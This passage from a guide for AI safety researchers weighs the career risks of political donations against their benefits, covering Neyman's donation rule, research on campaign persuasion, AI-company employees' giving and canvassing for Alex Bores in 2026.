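The author's best guess is that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes a civil service job about 20% harder to get. If that means the applicant's chances fall by a fifth, someone with a 50% chance of being hired would drop to 40%. The author thinks lacking a security clearance has about the same effect. The effect of donating is larger for more prominent posts. It seems to be small for technical jobs without a leadership role, although this is based only on what one trusted contact in the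 federal government said.

Political appointments are much more sensitive. The author heard of one person who lost a fairly important appointment over a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier, and of many similar cases, but of none in the civil service. In *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, Filan reports that several people in AI governance gave a similar warning, having seen candidates for AI policy posts rule themselves out by donating less than $10. Filan presents this as something people have said that seems right. These stories are good evidence that a tiny donation can prevent an appointment, but they don't show how often this happens, and the two writers may have heard some of them from the same people.

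A donor cannot easily undo the damage, and giving to both parties does not make someone look neutral. The guide suggests that an applicant who has donated to Democrats would be forgiven only if they had a convincing story about a change of heart, had never switched parties before, and had given about five times as much to Republicans. Donations to Republicans who have opposed Trump can count against an applicant. Donations to the favored side help little unless they total more than about a million dollars. A spouse's donations can also matter for the most closely examined posts.

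Outside government, the risk is mostly limited to jobs in politics. Congressional offices and some think tanks sometimes look at an applicant's donations. The author knew of no case in which an ordinary donor's record had harmed an organisation the donor ran, unless it worked directly with the government.

### Removals at the federal testing centre

In the best-documented case of an AI specialist losing a federal post, the reported reason was his work for a former employer. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for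 Anthropic. A department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still being onboarded.

Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Burns's removal may therefore have had more to do with that dispute than with how the administration treats AI safety researchers in general.

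His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and nothing in the reporting links his departure to his politics. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in the centre's work and that its staff now reported informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). If that arrangement lasts, formally non-political posts at the centre may become harder to get for anyone with a partisan record.

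None of these reports mentions a donation, but that is only weak evidence that donations don't matter, since agencies rarely explain their rejections. Burns's case better fits the guide author's suspicion that public ties to AI safety, or to effective altruism (a movement to work out how to do the most good, to which many in the field belong), were a bigger obstacle than party, and had been under President Biden too. Burns could not have protected himself by avoiding political donations.

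### A quiz for researchers

The guide advises against political donations for anyone who would give less than $500 a year, anyone who is seriously considering a policy career and would work for a Republican administration, and students who have not yet chosen a career. It makes its main exception for people who would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years and do not want a political appointment under a Democrat, and advises them to give only to Republicans.

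Everyone else can take a quiz. It adds points for things that would help someone get and do a job in the Trump administration, and subtracts points for things that would count against them. Anyone who scores 11 or more should not donate to Democrats and should consider moving into government now. The author calls the scoring "kind of silly" but expects it to work better than half an hour of worrying without it.

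Joanna and Craig are invented researchers. Joanna is 28 and works on AI alignment at a charity in Berkeley. She is a registered Democrat, gave $50 to Kamala Harris in 2024 and would not move to Washington. Craig is 41 and leads a team that tests models at a large AI company. He has never donated, votes for candidates from both parties and would take a large pay cut to work for the government under any president.

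| Quiz item | Joanna | Craig |
|---|---|---|
| Could get a security clearance | +2 | +2 |
| Willing to work in the Trump administration | 0 | +3 |
| Works well with people of any politics | +1 | +1 |
| Reliable, with steady high-quality output (two items) | +2 | +2 |
| US citizen | +1 | +1 |
| Two years or more at a large AI company | 0 | +1 |
| At least 30, and fairly senior (two items) | 0 | +2 |
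| Might one day lead a government research centre | 0 | +2 |
| Publicly associated with AI safety | −1 | −1 |
| Has worked at a strongly AI safety-affiliated institution | −1 | 0 |
| Registered Democrat | −0.5 | 0 |
| Donation to Harris in 2024 (three items) | −4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−0.5** | **13** |

Joanna can donate to whomever she likes. Without the Harris donation and the party registration, she would score 4, still far below the cut-off, so her $50 donation did not deprive her of anything she was likely to get.

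Craig should hold back. If he gave Alex Bores $3,500, he would lose three points: one for giving to a Democrat at all, one for giving at least $1,000, and one for doing so in the past four years. That would leave him with 10, just below the score at which the quiz's advice is to abstain. The first large donation does most of the damage, which explains this seemingly perverse result. A $25 gift to Joe Biden in 2020 would also have lost him three points, one for giving to a Democrat and two for giving to a Democratic presidential candidate who ran against Trump.

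The quiz is specific to the Trump administration. It gives two points for enthusiasm about Trump's agenda and three for willingness to serve under him. Someone hoping for a post under a Democratic president in 2029 would need different questions.

### Neyman's rule

Eric Neyman, who has written about political giving for several years, reduced the choice to a single inequality. In October 2025 Neyman, in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, urged readers to give Bores the $7,000 maximum for the primary and general elections. He also worked out who should refuse for the sake of a future career in government. His rule uses two numbers:

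- *p* is the chance that the donor will one day seek a federal job.
- *r* is the good she would do in that job, as a fraction of the good that electing Bores would do. If she would do a fiftieth as much good, *r* is 2%.

The derivation has four steps.

1. **The benefit.** Neyman estimated that $7,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by about 0.07 percentage points. Someone willing to make this donation would probably also give to a few similar candidates later, so he roughly tripled the figure, to 0.2 percentage points, or 0.002.
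2. **The chance of harm.** He put the chance that the administration in office would discriminate by donation at 50%. If it did, he guessed, the donation would cost a technical researcher the job 20% of the time. Together these make 10%. For governance researchers, whose posts are more political, he used 40% in place of 20%, which makes 20%.
3. **The expected loss.** The donor loses something only if she seeks a job, and then she loses the good she would have done in it. For a technical researcher the expected loss is 0.1 × *p* × *r*.
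4. **The comparison.** Donating does more good than harm if 0.1 × *p* × *r* is less than 0.002, which means that *p* × *r* must be below 0.02, or 2%. For a governance researcher the loss is twice as large, so the limit is 1%.

Neyman guessed that a typical technical safety researcher has a *p* of 5–10% and an *r* of 1–3%. The product is at most 0.3%, far below the limit, so such a researcher should donate. A governance researcher with a 50% chance of seeking a federal job and an *r* of 2% is exactly at her limit of 1%, and Neyman considered typical governance researchers a close call. Someone who could run the government's testing centre might do half as much good there as Bores would in Congress, and she should abstain if there is more than a 4% chance that she will seek such a post.

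Every input is a guess, and the limits shift a good deal when the guesses change:

| Assumption | Limit for technical researchers | Limit for governance researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman's own guesses | 2% | 1% |
| The donor gives only to Bores | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| Every administration discriminates | 1% | 0.5% |
| Money is half as effective | 1% | 0.5% |
| All three of these changes together | 0.18% | 0.09% |
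| A donation is a quarter as likely to cost the job | 8% | 4% |

No single one of these changes alters the advice to most technical researchers. The advice starts to fail only if all three pessimistic changes apply at once, which would put a researcher with a *p* of 10% and an *r* of 2% slightly over the limit. For governance researchers, a single change can reverse the answer. The rule is therefore fairly reliable for people who are unlikely to want a government job, but not much help to those who are torn.

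Neyman scaled the limit with the size of the donation, because halving a donation halves the good it does but barely reduces the harm to the donor's career. At $250 the limit for a technical researcher is about 0.07%, which even a person with little interest in government may exceed. For this reason, both he and the guide discourage small donations. For someone who has recently given to Democrats, most of the career harm is already done, and Neyman thought that even the head of an important safety team should probably donate if she had given $1,000 to a Democrat in 2022.

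The rule counts only the good that a donor does for the world. It leaves out what losing a career would mean to her, as well as the risks to immigrants. Green card holders may lawfully donate, but Neyman estimated a 1–2% chance that giving to Democrats would stop one of them from becoming a citizen, mostly in futures where the United States has become far more like a dictatorship. Bores's defeat does not count against the calculation, which assumed he had only a 20% chance at the outset, but his donors remain on the public record even though he lost.

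### Arguments against holding back

In a comment on Neyman's post, Marcus Abramovitch argued that the worry about public donations is overblown, since hardly anyone looks up other people's donations, a gift to Bores is easy to defend, and politicians forgive much worse. JD Vance had wondered whether Trump was "America's Hitler" in a private message that later became public, and Trump still made him vice president. Another commenter, Dicentra, called the claim that hardly anyone looks up donations irresponsible advice for anyone who might enter government. People working there had told Dicentra that the administration was illegally checking applicants' records of support for Democrats. Nine days later Abramovitch retreated on that point by "maybe 20% or so", but still thought that people greatly overestimate their chances of moving into government.

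Both are probably right, but about different people. Joanna has little to fear because nobody in her line of work will check, while a candidate for a political appointment should assume that somebody will. Vance is a poor model for either of them. He had won Trump's endorsement and a Senate seat before he joined the ticket, and a researcher with a bad donation record has nothing comparable to offer.

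There is also an objection of principle to holding back, which is that an administration that can frighten experts out of supporting its opponents merely by hinting that it checks has every reason to keep hinting. The guide compares strong versions of the career worry to "giving into blackmail". Its author sympathizes with people who ignore the worry and donate as they please, but sets the question aside and writes for those who would otherwise give nothing. One researcher's defiant donation will not change how the White House hires, and the government may lose one of the few applicants who understand the technology. Defiance would work better if many people did it openly. One commenter on the guide suggested that if the same few hundred people regularly gave to candidates of both parties who took AI risk seriously, officials would come to see the donations as a sign of concern about AI rather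 than party loyalty. Another doubted that this would become common enough, because most donors care more about their party than about any one issue. Press coverage so far supports the second commenter, since the Washington Examiner and Fox News both presented Anthropic's connections as ties to Democrats.

The most serious objection to staying off the record is that if every researcher does it, the field can end up with a few more officials but no allies in Congress, even though each researcher's caution may be sensible on its own. A legislator who takes on the AI industry can expect a super PAC to spend millions against him, as Bores found. If every expert who agrees with him stays off the record in case a government job comes up, he faces that spending without the people best placed to support him, and other legislators will notice.

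The guide recommends that the few people best suited to a very senior government role of this kind avoid political donations, and that the rest feel free to give. It estimates that between one and five people will need to step into such a role, and says it is hard to imagine that the government would urgently need more than 40 while still being picky about donations. Forty is about 5% of those qualified, which implies a pool of roughly 800. If the other 760 each gave one candidate the $3,500 maximum for a primary, the total would be about $2.7 million.

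Candidates lose little when experts withhold small donations. A commenter on Filan's post imagined 20,000 sympathisers giving $50 each. The resulting $1 million would pay for one or two small campaigns but would make little difference if spread over dozens of races.

The division of labour depends on people judging their own prospects honestly, but they have a reason not to, because staying neutral is cheaper than donating and feels responsible. The guide's author had met many people with a story about why they in particular had to stay neutral, including some with no plans to enter government, and noticed that they rarely took any other step that neutrality would require. The author also doubts that keeping one's options open is enough to get a good post. People who got one had usually first spent six to twelve months writing about policy and getting to know people in Washington. A researcher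 who doesn't donate because she wants such a post should be doing that work as well. If she doesn't intend to start, she has little reason not to donate.

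## Giving money

A researcher who wants to donate can give to a candidate's campaign, a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Her choice affects how much she may give, who spends the money and who learns her name.

| | Campaign | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in 2026 | $3,500 per election, so $7,000 for a primary and a general election | None | None |
| Who controls the money | The candidate | The group, which may not coordinate its spending with the candidate | The group, which may spend only part of its budget on elections |
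| Who sees the donor's name | Anyone who searches the FEC's database | Anyone who searches the FEC's database | Usually only the group |

### Control, scale and timing

Candidates prefer hard money because they decide how to spend it, whether on staff, rallies or the advertisements they think will work. A super PAC spends part of its money on its own salaries. The political strategist Brendan Steinhauser says in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* that candidates want a fully funded campaign first and a super PAC's millions second. Schwartz and Mort point out in *2022 Midterms Cost Per Vote Analysis* that campaigns also get more airtime for each dollar, because candidates pay lower advertising rates than outside groups.

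An outside group can hurt the candidate it supports. Public First's backing gave Alex Bores's opponents a reason to call him beholden to billionaires. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, had such close ties to his campaign that a watchdog group raised concerns about illegal coordination, according to Transformer. Donors to a super PAC have little control over either problem.

The advantage of super PACs is that each donor can give far more than to a campaign. Raising $1 million for a primary campaign takes 286 people giving $3,500 each. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave Dream NYC $790,000, according to Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho and Waldron's analysis of AI workers' donations.

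Timing matters more for hard money. Neyman wanted supporters to give Bores the full $7,000 on the day his campaign launched, even though half of it was for a general election in a safe seat. The whole sum would count in the early fundraising totals that unions and politicians look at before endorsing anyone, and donors would get the second half back if Bores lost the primary. (Refunds can be slow: one donor to an earlier campaign waited nine months.) Neyman also asked readers to use a donation link with a code that told the campaign they cared about AI safety. The last quarterly reporting period before the primary ended on 31 March 2026. After that, the second $3,500 had little value as a signal, and Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) recommended giving only the first $3,500.

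Donations to campaigns are not tax-deductible. Employees of AI companies often hold shares that have risen greatly in value. They can give those shares to a 501(c)(4) without paying the capital gains tax they would owe if they sold them, but they do not get this advantage when they give to a campaign.

### Public First's unnamed donors

By the spring of 2026 the nonprofit Public First Action had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million. Anthropic, its only publicly known donor, had barred it from using the gift in elections, so Transformer concluded that the money came from anonymous donors. Transformer called this ironic for a group that wants AI companies to be more open and lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue.

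Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had given $500,000 directly to one of the group's super PACs under his own name. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep other donors' names private "seems pretty standard".

Cohen is right that the practice is common and legal. But Public First Action accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, and Leading the Future's main super PAC names all its donors. Leading the Future also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not name its donors, but this is not its main tool for influencing elections. Some of Public First Action's donors may have wanted to avoid harming their careers by giving publicly, which is an understandable reason for secrecy. Secrecy would also hide a donor with a financial stake in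 an AI company, though, and voters cannot tell which kind of donor paid for the advertisements they see.

The sums later grew. Between April and June 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent heavily to support Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That was about three times what Jobs and Democracy PAC received in the same period from Public First PAC, which must name its donors.

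### What a donation to Bores was supposed to buy

Neyman's October 2025 post contains an unusually detailed public estimate of what a political donation achieves. It starts from the fact that a few extra votes matter only if the candidate would otherwise lose narrowly. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, and the price of one extra vote at $300. The rest is arithmetic:

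| Step | Given on launch day | Given later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 votes at $300 each | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of one percentage point in the chance of winning (divide by 1.6) | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| After allowing for the extra value of early money (divide by 2.5 or by 2) | $75,000 | $95,000 |
| After allowing for the other side's response (divide by 0.9) | **$85,000** | **$105,000** |

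At the launch-day price, a $3,500 donation raised Bores's chance of winning by about 0.04 percentage points. A $7,000 donation raised it by about 0.08 points, slightly more than the 0.07 Neyman used when he weighed donations against careers.

To get the 1.6%, Neyman guessed that Micah Lasher would win 35% of the vote, Bores 25%, the city council member Erik Bottcher 15%, and other candidates the rest. He then ran a simulation that allowed for large errors in these guesses. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45% of the runs. Neyman expected about 90,000 people to vote, so 1,000 votes was slightly more than one point, and he raised the figure to 1.6%.

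He had no good source for the cost of winning a vote. He took $100 as typical for a primary with little media attention, based on experts' casual remarks and his own sense of campaigns. He tripled that figure because the campaign would already be well funded in such a rich district and because advertising in New York is expensive.

Neyman based his multipliers for early money on what political operatives had told him, which was that it was worth two to four times as much as late money. He chose the low end because operatives have an incentive to make donors feel rushed. He gave launch-day donations a slightly higher multiplier because campaigns announce how much they raised in the first 24 hours. Bottcher had raised $683,000 on his first day, a state record, and Neyman thought that beating it would change how people saw Bores.

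The last step is a 10% discount for the chance that donations to Bores would provoke Leading the Future. Neyman thought it 80% likely that the group would enter the race however little Bores raised, and guessed that if a big launch drew it in, it would spend about $2 million. According to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026), the group did enter and spent about $8.2 million against him. That is about four times Neyman's guess, but the 10% discount may still have been large enough, because the group might have spent as much against a candidate who had raised less.

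### Why the same donation was worth less in April

Six months later, Neyman estimated that $3,500 would gain Bores about five votes and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That was about a quarter of the launch-day value, even though Neyman now put Bores's chance of winning at 30%, up from 20%.

The campaign could no longer use the money to show early strength, so Neyman dropped the launch-day multiplier of 2.5. The race had stayed close, which made each vote about 1.5 times as valuable. But Bores and the outside groups had raised more than Neyman expected, so each extra dollar bought less, and Neyman had become slightly more sceptical about campaign spending in general. For these two reasons he divided by another 2.5. Together the changes give 1.5 ÷ (2.5 × 2.5), or 0.24, which reduces the original 0.04 points to about 0.01. The implied price of a vote had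 risen from $300 to $700.

*Gears for political races* (2026), a LessWrong post by a volunteer for Bores, gives similar figures, estimating that $3,500 was worth about 25 votes on launch day and about four in June. The agreement is weak confirmation at most, since both writers were helping the same campaign and the post gives no separate derivation for its figures. Money was worth even less in the last few days because campaigns have to book advertisements about five days ahead, as Shapira told potential donors in *EMERGENCY EPISODE*.

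Neyman's estimates describe the effect of one additional donation, and he warned readers not to conclude that $8.5 million would guarantee a victory. The volunteer's post comes closer to that kind of reasoning. It estimates that if 100 people gave the maximum on the first day, or $700,000 in total, the chance of a candidate like Bores winning would rise by about eight percentage points. Neyman's launch-day price implies the same gain, which may be reasonable for a campaign that needs to look serious. The post also notes that the typical open-seat candidate who raises substantial money has only 28 donors who give the maximum, so a small organised group could stand out.

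### From one seat to existential risk

Neyman also estimated how much good Bores would do in office. He expressed it as a reduction in existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. His estimate was one in 5,000, the product of four numbers:

- The risk is 5 percentage points lower if the US government makes generally wise decisions about AI than if it makes generally unwise ones.
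- Congress accounts for 10% of the importance of the government's decisions.
- Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI.
- The result doubles, because Bores might do as much good again outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary.

The product is 0.02%. A $7,000 donation on launch day would therefore have reduced existential risk by about one in six million. In a world of eight billion people, that is equivalent to saving about 1,300 lives at a little over $5 each. Few charities save lives for anything close to that amount, which is why some people who take these estimates seriously give the legal maximum.

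All four numbers are guesses, and nobody has the data to check them. If each were half as large, the benefit would be one sixteenth of Neyman's estimate, or about 80 lives. The 2% reflects specific hopes that Bores would steer money towards safety research in large spending bills, improve the wording of AI laws, and sponsor a major safety bill if the political climate changed. Neyman thought the first alone might bring in $50 million a year.

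It is also debatable whether the effect is good or bad. One critic, replying to Neyman, pointed to Bores's statements in favour of AI innovation. The critic thought that the best hope was a ban on developing the most powerful models, and that Bores might resist one more firmly than an average Democrat with no strong views on AI. A reader of *Gears for political races* asked more generally what evidence there is that changing who wins an election has large effects on policy. The post leaves its argument about what one legislator can do for a future post.

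Michael Dickens, who writes about effective giving, checked the first half of the model, from donations to the chance of winning. *Epistemic Spot Check* (Dickens 2025) found its structure very reasonable but replaced most of Neyman's single numbers with ranges. For money given in 2025 after launch day, he gave a 50% chance that a percentage point cost between $36,000 and $380,000. He called the value of early money and the discount for the other side's response "completely made up". The price of a vote mattered most, and his range for it was the widest, with the high end ten times the low end. In 15 minutes of searching, he found one published estimate, $145 per vote in general elections in the 1990s, and concluded that $300 for New York sounded about right.

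### Does campaign advertising move votes?

Experiments offer a way to test whether votes are for sale at anything like $300. The results depend heavily on the kind of election.

In general elections, campaigns seem to persuade almost nobody. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertisements. Most compared voters a campaign had contacted with similar voters it had left alone. The average effect on voters' choices was zero. The best guess from the earlier studies was that contact in the last two months persuaded one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate was one in 175. Kalla and Broockman think this is because nearly everyone follows a party label by election day.

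Candidates in a primary share a party label, so campaigns can persuade voters more easily. The average effect in primaries was a gain of 4.5 percentage points, which Kalla and Broockman describe as clear. But they had only seven estimates, and the margin of error ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4. The largest estimate, 42 points for a candidate who went door to door, is the least precise.

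J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?* describes the political scientist Alan Gerber's tests of campaign mail in congressional primary and general elections. He compared vote totals in randomly chosen wards that received the mailings with totals in wards that did not. In a primary with 38,155 households, the mailings raised the candidate's share of the vote by 1.4 percentage points, and the estimate was fairly precise. In a general election with 93,189 households, they raised it by 0.01 points. In a primary with 90,000 voters, 1.4 points is 1,260 votes, enough to decide a close race but not most races.

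Mail is cheap and easy to test, but large campaigns spend much more on video. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. In each of 59 experiments, some people watched campaign advertisements and others watched one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. They worked no better during the primaries than in the autumn, but the candidates were already famous, and voters know far less about someone like Bores.

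If the 0.7-point estimate is right, a campaign gains one vote for about every 143 people who watch an advertisement. At $300 a vote, it could pay about $2.10 per viewer. This makes Neyman's price plausible but does not confirm it, because people answered the survey straight after watching and persuasion tends to fade. In a later field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised online advertisements by area and also found a small effect, this time on the Democratic share of the actual vote.

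Small effects can still matter if a campaign reaches enough people. Researchers who analysed more than 2,250 elections reported in Newsday that television advertising made a substantial difference in House and Senate races, and a larger one in races for other statewide offices. They compared counties where one party advertised more than the other, including neighbouring counties in different television markets. They studied general elections, so their results do not show the effect in primaries. Hewitt et al. (2024) add that it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade people. Campaigns can find out by running experiments, but this mainly benefits rich campaigns, which can afford to show the winning advertisement widely.

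Simple comparisons of spending and results are much weaker evidence. *Money's Not Enough* (Institute for Free Speech, 2022) found that the candidate who spent less won nearly 30% of the competitive 2020 House primaries it examined. The institute, an advocacy group, presents this as a sign that money does not decide elections, but it also means that the bigger spender won about 70% of the time. Neither figure shows how spending affects results, because donors also prefer candidates who look likely to win.

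It is also unclear how quickly further advertising becomes less effective. The Newsday researchers found that each additional advertisement loses only a little of its effect, even at very high numbers, and *Gears for political races* claims that returns hardly diminish. Neyman assumed diminishing returns in the April figures, and the New York race supports that assumption. Outside groups spent $27 million there, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). At $300 a vote, that would have bought 90,000 votes, as many as Neyman expected the whole district to cast.

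The research therefore gives some support to donating early to a little-known candidate in a primary, where voters have few other cues. It gives much less support to donating late in a race already full of advertisements, and almost none to the idea that persuasion will swing many votes in the general election.

### The Iowa comparison

*Gears for political races* uses the 2026 Democratic primary for the Senate in Iowa as an example of the effect of campaign spending. By its account, Zach Wahls was leading Josh Turek by about 15 points when a super PAC spent about $10 million in support of Turek. The polls then swung, and Turek won by about 25 points. The post estimates that the spending moved the margin between the two candidates by 75,000 votes, or about $130 for each vote of change in the margin. It raises this figure to $200 to allow for other causes, and acknowledges that advertising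 costs far more in Manhattan.

The spending was unusually large. Tan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that VoteVets, a group that works to elect Democratic veterans and their relatives, had spent more than $8 million on advertisements for Turek by mid-May. The final total passed $10 million, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress.

The polls also moved toward Turek. Prediction Hunt's *Turek at 40% to Win Iowa Senate Nom Despite Trailing Wahls* (2026) reports a March poll that had Wahls 18 points ahead. The same site's *Will Turek Win Iowa's Democratic Senate Primary at 63%?* reports two later polls that had Turek ahead, by 48% to 28% in late April and by 52% to 31% in May. A swing of nearly 40 points in a few weeks is hard to explain without the heavy advertising for one side during that time.

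It is much harder to say how much of the swing the advertising caused, because nobody knows how Turek would have done without it. Early primary polls often measure little more than name recognition, and at least one Iowa poll was slanted. National Republicans commissioned it in February with questions designed to favour Wahls, according to *A hard look at the cases for and against Josh Turek*, a post on the Iowa politics blog Bleeding Heartland. Turek also had a record likely to appeal to voters once they learned about it, including two Paralympic gold medals in wheelchair basketball and a legislative seat he won by six votes in Republican territory. VoteVets may have chosen him because it expected him to do well. Wahls made the spending itself an issue by attacking it in the last weeks of the race.

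The price per net vote is sensitive to these assumptions. If Wahls's true early lead was 5 points instead of 15, the swing was 30 points instead of 40, and a net vote cost about $180. If advertising caused only a quarter of the 40-point swing, a net vote cost about $530. Both figures are averages over $10 million of spending, but a donor considering $3,500 needs to know how many votes additional money would gain.

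The choice of example is also a weakness, because a campaigner who wants to show that money works will naturally pick a race that the side with the money won. The race in New York's 12th district would suggest the opposite, because groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million for Bores, by Fearn's account, and he lost. Neither race shows the effect of money, because each happened only once.

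### Who gave

Employees of AI companies became significant donors in 2026. Transformer searched federal filings up to the end of March and found 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, from people who listed Anthropic as their employer. People who listed OpenAI made 162 donations, worth more than $300,000. The average Anthropic donor gave more than $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. The median was $6,500. A few large donors raised the average, including one who gave more than $146,000 across several campaigns.

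By then, Anthropic staff had given $186,000 to Bores and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener. Transformer also found donors at organisations with more reason to look neutral. These included Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which do safety research, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field that also funds Transformer.

Mission Local's figures cover January 2025 to June 2026 and include super PACs. They leave out the companies' executives, some of whom gave far more:

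| Employees of | To Bores's campaign | To Wiener's campaign | To super PACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $254,000 from 45 people | About $200,000 from 34 people | $2.2 million to Public First from five people; $790,000 to Dream NYC from one |
| OpenAI | $86,000 from 16 people | $93,000 from 17 people | $205,000 to the Guardrails Alliance from two people; $200,000 to Dream NYC from one |
| Google DeepMind | No figure given | About $19,000 from four people | $250,000 to Public First from one person |

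Fewer people donated to Bores from OpenAI than from Anthropic, but they gave almost as much on average, about $5,400 compared with $5,600. Donors from the two companies gave his campaign $340,000 in total, about one eightieth of what outside groups spent on the race. Super PAC donations were much more concentrated, with six Anthropic employees accounting for nearly $3 million.

At OpenAI, most of the super PAC money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society. He gave $200,000 each to the Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC. With his gifts to candidates, his total came to at least $428,000, according to Fearn. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Three colleagues, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave the Guardrails Alliance $5,000 each,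 and the group said at least three more OpenAI employees would appear in later filings.

OpenAI employees gave more than a quarter of the roughly $742,000 that the Guardrails Alliance reported receiving up to the end of June. Press reports of the group's launch gave a higher figure of about $5 million, which may have included pledges.

Some donors have publicly explained their donations. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind safety researcher, gave at least half of the DeepMind money that went to Wiener. He told Mission Local that he was worried partly because no law requires AI companies to tell the federal government about cybersecurity incidents. Most donors have said nothing in public, and filings don't record reasons, so an Anthropic employee who gives to Wiener may care about AI, housing or both.

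The employer field in a filing can also be out of date. One person who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 was still listed as an OpenAI employee on later donations of $17,500, so nearly 6% of Transformer's total for OpenAI was counted for the wrong company. The field does not show whether a donor works on safety, sales or payroll. Transformer reported that many of OpenAI's largest donors seemed to work in areas related to safety, but it had to look beyond the employer's name to find that out.

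Totals added up from the filings can be too low or too high. They may miss small donors because of the $200 threshold, and adding together the receipts of several super PACs may count the same money twice. For example, Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June and passed $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so that money appears in both PACs' receipts.

The donors do not speak for their colleagues either. Zhao Li, who studies companies' political activity at New York University, described them to Mission Local as a subset of workers with strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, secure jobs. Researchers on temporary visas are not allowed to donate, and others stay off the record to protect their careers. The figures also exclude any gifts employees made to the nonprofit Public First Action.

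## Volunteering, organising and joining a campaign

Researchers whose visas bar them from donating, or who prefer to stay out of the donation records, can still volunteer for a campaign. In spring 2026, a group of people from AI safety and effective altruism volunteered for Alex Bores, as one of them describes in the LessWrong post *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*. They canvassed on the street, asked friends to vote or donate, and organised shifts for other people. Volunteers could also phone voters or use an app that checked their contacts against the district's list of registered voters.

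### A canvassing shift

Bores's volunteers usually talked to passers-by on street corners rather than knocking on doors, as canvassers do in many districts, because Manhattan is mostly apartment buildings. Chorus for Bores' *Weekday Canvassing (Afternoon)*, a sign-up page, gives the plan for one shift. The volunteers met at 12:30 in a park in Hell's Kitchen, where an experienced canvasser trained them briefly, handed out materials and assigned each of them an area nearby. They canvassed until three and then went to a café to swap stories. Fourteen people came. Anyone with an ordinary office job would have needed time off to join them.

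Canvassers first check that the person is a registered Democrat who lives in the district, since nobody else can vote in the primary. They try to persuade undecided voters, and they ask supporters for contact details so that the campaign can remind them to vote once the polls open. In *Gears for political races*, the volunteer Tom Smith thought these reminders were worth the effort because more than 70% of people do not vote.

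The campaign had few employees. Its canvassing leads, who Smith believed earned $30 an hour, did scheduling and paperwork late into the night. Volunteers could take over some of the recruiting. One commenter on Smith's post had canvassed for 40 hours and sent about 20 messages inviting friends along. Seven friends joined, and they brought three more people. The commenter guessed that the messages had won up to five times as many votes as their own canvassing, but thought the messages worked only because they invited friends to canvass together.

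### Votes per hour

Smith estimated that an hour of canvassing gained Bores a third of a net vote if the canvasser was good and a tenth if not. Smith assumed about three meaningful conversations an hour. In a typical one, an undecided voter ends up about 70% likely to choose Bores over Micah Lasher, a gain of 20 percentage points. Smith halved that gain because the voter might stay at home or might be overstating the change. That leaves a tenth of a vote per conversation, or 0.3 votes an hour, and Smith thought the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

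All of this depends on canvassers' impressions of their own conversations. When Smith asked them how many people they had persuaded, they tended to say about one an hour, three times Smith's own estimate. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, based on about 160 hours of experience across several campaigns, reports four to eight persuasive conversations an hour and estimates that each made the voter at least 15% more likely to choose Bores. If that means 15 percentage points, it comes to at least 0.6 to 1.2 votes an hour before any discount. Another commenter said that Smith's third of a vote an hour matched their own experience, but considered a four-hour shift good if it brought one solid conversation and a few weaker ones. These volunteers do not all mean the same thing by a good conversation.

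Smith's figures can also be used to compare canvassing with donating. If a $3,500 donation won 25 votes on launch day and four in June, an hour of good canvassing was worth as much as a donation of about $47 on launch day or about $290 in June. For a weaker canvasser, the equivalent donations were $14 and $88. On these estimates, someone who can do both should donate early and canvass later in the campaign.

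Smith ranked contacting friends above canvassing. He thought people could often win two to four votes in their first few hours of messaging friends, and that very sociable people could win more than ten. But few people have enough friends in one congressional district to keep this up for long, while a canvasser can go out every day.

### A hundred people for two weeks

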